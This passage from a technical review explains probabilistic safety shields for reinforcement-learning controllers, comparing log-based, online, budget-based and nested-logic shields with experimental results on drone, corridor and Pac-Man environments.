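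Both take little compute at runtime because they only keep a running total. But neither is satisfactory in practice, as the experiments below show.

### Using up the whole risk limit

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between these extremes. A saturated shield is safe, but would become unsafe if it left any additional controller unchanged. In the gust example, one saturated shield permits the harmful action only on the left and another only on the right. A third lets the controller choose it with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, for a maximum risk of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 50%. Safety alone gives no reason to prefer one of these shields to another.

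Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. Instead, they approach it step by step with recorded choices from a log of the controller's behaviour:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the actions with the lowest risk.
2. Take a recorded choice, together with the history that led to it, and add it to the choices the shield allows.
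3. Calculate the highest total risk that any controller could now reach behind the shield.
4. Keep the addition if this risk is within the limit, and discard it otherwise.

Suppose the log from the gust example contains the harmful action on the left, followed by the harmful action on the right. The program accepts the first, which brings the highest possible risk to 50%, and rejects the second, which would bring it to 100%. If the order were reversed, it would accept the right action and reject the left one. An unimportant choice early in the log can therefore prevent the shield from ever allowing a more useful one. The designer can avoid this by filtering the early entries.

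The shield can also learn to allow more choices while it operates. It starts without a log and allows only the safest actions. After each episode, the program reviews the choices the controller proposed and adds those that fit within the limit to the ones the shield allows. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice when the controller first proposes it, but may allow it in the next episode.

Updating the shield after every step would let an acceptable choice go ahead immediately, but Heck and colleagues prove that this can break the limit, even though every shield in the sequence is safe. If the gust blows the drone left, the program calculates that the harmful action on the left fits within the limit and allows it. If the gust had blown the drone right, the program would have started from the same shield, with no record of a choice on the left, and allowed the harmful action on the right.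 Controller B would therefore crash every time. If the program updates the shield only between episodes, what the shield allows on each side is already fixed when the gust arrives.

Heck and colleagues call the version built from a log "offline" and the version that grows between episodes "online". Unlike the online shields of 2020, their online version doesn't analyse the near future during operation.

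### Comparing the shields

Heck and colleagues ran experiments on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device that serves requests, and two drone delivery tasks. They paired each model with three controllers. The greedy one ignored safety, the timid one had learned to prefer safe choices, and the third chose at random. Testing each pair at three risk limits gave 36 combinations. They built the log-based shields from a million steps of each controller's behaviour.

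A model checker calculated the exact risk for most shields. The optimistic and pessimistic shields and the one that grows between episodes required simulation, with three runs of a million steps each. Permissiveness was the expected share of the controller's choices that the shield allowed over a 50-step episode.

The table shows the greedy controller's results in the smaller drone task. Without a shield, this controller crashed in 24% of runs. Each cell gives the risk with the shield, then the share of choices allowed.

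| Shield | Limit 1% | Limit 5% | Limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 20.7% |
| Additive rule | 0.1% / 21.1% | 0.1% / 21.1% | 24.0% / 100% |
| Optimistic | 16.1% / 59.1% | 23.4% / 81.3% | 24.2% / 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 20.7% |
| Built from a log | 1.0% / 21.8% | 5.0% / 25.9% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Growing between episodes | 0.9% / 21.4% | 4.9% / 25.4% | 16.0% / 53.8% |
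| Built from a log, without memory | 0% / 20.8% | 0% / 20.8% | 5.4% / 23.9% |

With a limit of 20%, the log-based shield allowed about three times as many choices as the classical shield and used exactly the permitted risk. The additive rule allowed every choice and exceeded the limit. With a limit of 1%, the log-based shield gained only one percentage point over the classical shield. In this task, most of the greedy controller's choices seem too dangerous for any strict limit.

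The additive rule exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It often behaved either like a classical shield or as if there were no shield. The relative rule always behaved exactly like the classical shield, because all four models include a way to avoid every risk. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one, so its theoretical advantage made no practical difference.

The new shields weren't always the most permissive of those that stayed within the limit. In the smaller drone task, the timid controller crashed in only 1.4% of runs without a shield. With a limit of 20%, the additive rule blocked none of its choices, while the log-based shield blocked 14.5%. For the random controller, the additive rule allowed 83.9% of choices at a risk of 5.2%, while the log-based shield allowed 72.2%, no more than the classical shield.

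This is probably because a shield with memory makes a separate decision for every history. A random controller rarely repeats a history, so even a million recorded steps are little help in predicting its next run. A "memoryless" shield makes one decision per state, whatever history led there. With the random controller, it allowed 81.2% of choices. But it can't make a permission depend on earlier risks, which explains its poor result in the table. In most combinations, the log-based shield came close to its final permissiveness within 40,000 steps.

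The new shields need more computation to run than the old ones. Heck and colleagues measured the difference on one processor core, using the greedy controller with a limit of 20%. The smaller drone model has 1,859 states and the larger one has about 87,000.

| Shield | Small drone model: decisions per second | Extra memory | Large drone model: decisions per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
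| Classical | 2,700 | 2 MB | 2,200 | 11 MB |
| Additive rule | 2,600 | 2 MB | 2,200 | 14 MB |
| Built from a log | 1,600 | 229 MB | 1,800 | 126 MB |
| Growing between episodes | 700 | 432 MB | 900 | 99 MB |
| Built from a log, without memory | 1,200 | 194 MB | 1,600 | 117 MB |

These speeds include the time for simulating the drone. In the small model, the log-based shield took about 0.2 milliseconds longer per decision than the classical shield, and the one that grows between episodes took about 1.1 milliseconds longer. The log-based shield solves a small optimisation problem for each decision to check whether the controller's choice is a mixture of choices the shield allows. The growing shield also spends time on its updates. The measurements are averages, so they don't show how long the slowest decisions took.

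Memory use depends on how many different histories the shield has stored, which is why the small model used more memory than the large one. The shield that grows between episodes also slows down when episodes are longer. In the small drone model, it made 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes but only 300 with 200-step episodes.

### Letting the controller divide the risk

The impossibility result applies to shields that know only the history and the current choice. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) requires more from the controller, which must choose an action and also divide a violation budget among the possible next states. The weighted average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget, and each new budget must be at least the lowest achievable risk from its state. The later robust shields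 follow the same rules, but with probability intervals instead of known probabilities.

In the gust example, the drone starts with a budget of 50%. The controller can assign 100% to the left and nothing to the right, which permits the harmful action only on the left. It can also do the reverse, or assign 50% to each side and choose the harmful action half the time on both. It can't assign 100% to both sides. The budget is divided before the gust arrives, so the shield doesn't need to observe the other branch.

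The shield also tracks the remaining budget instead of the history. In the shortcut example, the drone starts with a budget of 20%. The first shortcut carries a 10% risk of a crash, which uses 10 points. The other 10 points cover only the 90% of cases in which the drone survives, so its new budget is 10/0.9 ≈ 11.1%. The second shortcut would require 19%, so the shield blocks it. A drone that skips the first shortcut still has its 20% and can take the second.

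Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove the same two guarantees as for the robust shields. The total risk stays within the limit, and the best safe reward remains attainable if the program has the exact values of the lowest risks. These guarantees don't contradict the impossibility result, because the shield no longer works with every unmodified controller. A controller that outputs only actions would need an additional rule for dividing the budget.

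The program computes the lowest risks using a form of value iteration that never underestimates them. If it underestimated a risk, the controller could enter a state with a budget that no action can meet. Overestimates are safe but may exclude some good controllers. If at least one controller has a risk strictly below the limit, the lost reward shrinks towards zero as the estimates improve.

The experiments combined the shield with proximal policy optimization in six environments, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The smallest environment had 81 states, and the largest, a Pac-Man maze without the coins, had about 100,000. In four grid environments, the shielded agent came close to the highest possible reward of 1. In two tests with lava, it learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent, which took the direct and dangerous route while the shielded agent had to find a bridge or a detour.

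Two established algorithms treat safety as a cost. They learned to stay within the limits but did not earn good rewards in any environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that these algorithms learn slowly when the limit is very strict. When the limit was raised to 50%, one of them found a good policy in the two simplest environments, though much later than the shielded agent. The experiments included no other shields, so they don't show how much the budget improves on a simple threshold.

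The paper's claim that training incurs no "constraint violations" means that the risk of an accident stays within the allowed limit, not that no accidents happen. With a limit of 1% per episode, a thousand training episodes could still include about ten accidents.

### Limits that refer to other limits

A single limit on the total risk can't distinguish between a system that is always slightly at risk and one that is occasionally in serious danger. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, a conference paper from 2026, extend budgets to a logic that can express the difference. It is a restricted version of probabilistic computation tree logic, in which a formula can set a limit on a probability and then use that limit inside another formula. Their tests use the rule

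P≥0.9 ( G P≥0.6 ( G ¬unsafe ) )

The inner part, P≥0.6 (G ¬unsafe), is true in states from which the system has at least a 60% chance of staying safe forever. The whole formula requires at least a 90% probability that the system never leaves such states. In the paper's interpretation, a human operator might want to take over in the other states.

Suppose a drone has a 15% chance of drifting into an area where it crashes half the time, and is otherwise safe. Its total crash risk is 7.5%, which is within an ordinary limit of 10%. But it violates the nested rule, because in 15% of runs it reaches a state where its chance of survival is only 50%.

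The logic also allows several limits at once, such as at most a 1% risk of a collision and at most a 5% risk of an empty battery. It doesn't allow a choice between two such limits, or requirements that something good eventually happens.

The shield now needs a separate budget for each probability in the formula, so one lowest risk per state is no longer enough. From some position, a drone might achieve a 1% collision risk with a 10% battery risk, or a 4% collision risk with a 3% battery risk, but not 1% and 3% together. The program must therefore compute which combinations are possible in each state. If a neural network proposes a choice outside the permitted set, the shield mixes it with a known safe choice until the result falls within the set.

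Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the controller satisfies the formula both during and after training, and that the method can find the best controller among those that do. They tried it in four environments, the largest with over 100,000 states. However, they report only reward curves for this formula, with outer limits of 50% and 90%. They don't compare the method with others, give computing times or test a formula with several separate limits, so the trade-offs of using the richer logic remain unknown.

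### What the guarantees assume

The three approaches make different demands on the designer:

| | Built from a log or between episodes | One budget | A budget for each limit (*SC2*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | one limit on reaching bad states | one limit on reaching bad states | several limits, which may be nested |
| Works with an unmodified controller | yes | no | no |
| Leaves the best safe controller available | depends on the order of the recorded choices | yes, if the lowest risks are exact | yes, if the possible combinations are exact |
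| Average time per decision | about 0.4 to 1.5 milliseconds, including simulation | not reported | not reported |

All three methods require a finite MDP with known probabilities. Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows the whole model, and they leave the use of smaller models with only the safety-relevant parts to future work. The two methods with budgets already use such models, so they can leave out Pac-Man's coins.

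A shield that uses its whole risk limit has no margin for errors in these probabilities. Suppose the chance of a crash is really 15%, not 10%, for each shortcut and for the landing. The shield still lets the drone take one shortcut, because it calculates a risk of 19%, but the true risk is 1 − 0.85² = 27.75%. Classical shields, which use no probabilities, and robust shields, which use intervals, avoid this problem but are stricter.

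The shield that grows between episodes doesn't correct such errors either. It learns which risky actions its controller tends to choose, but its model of the environment stays the same. If the wind gets stronger, the shield still allows choices it accepted under the old probabilities.
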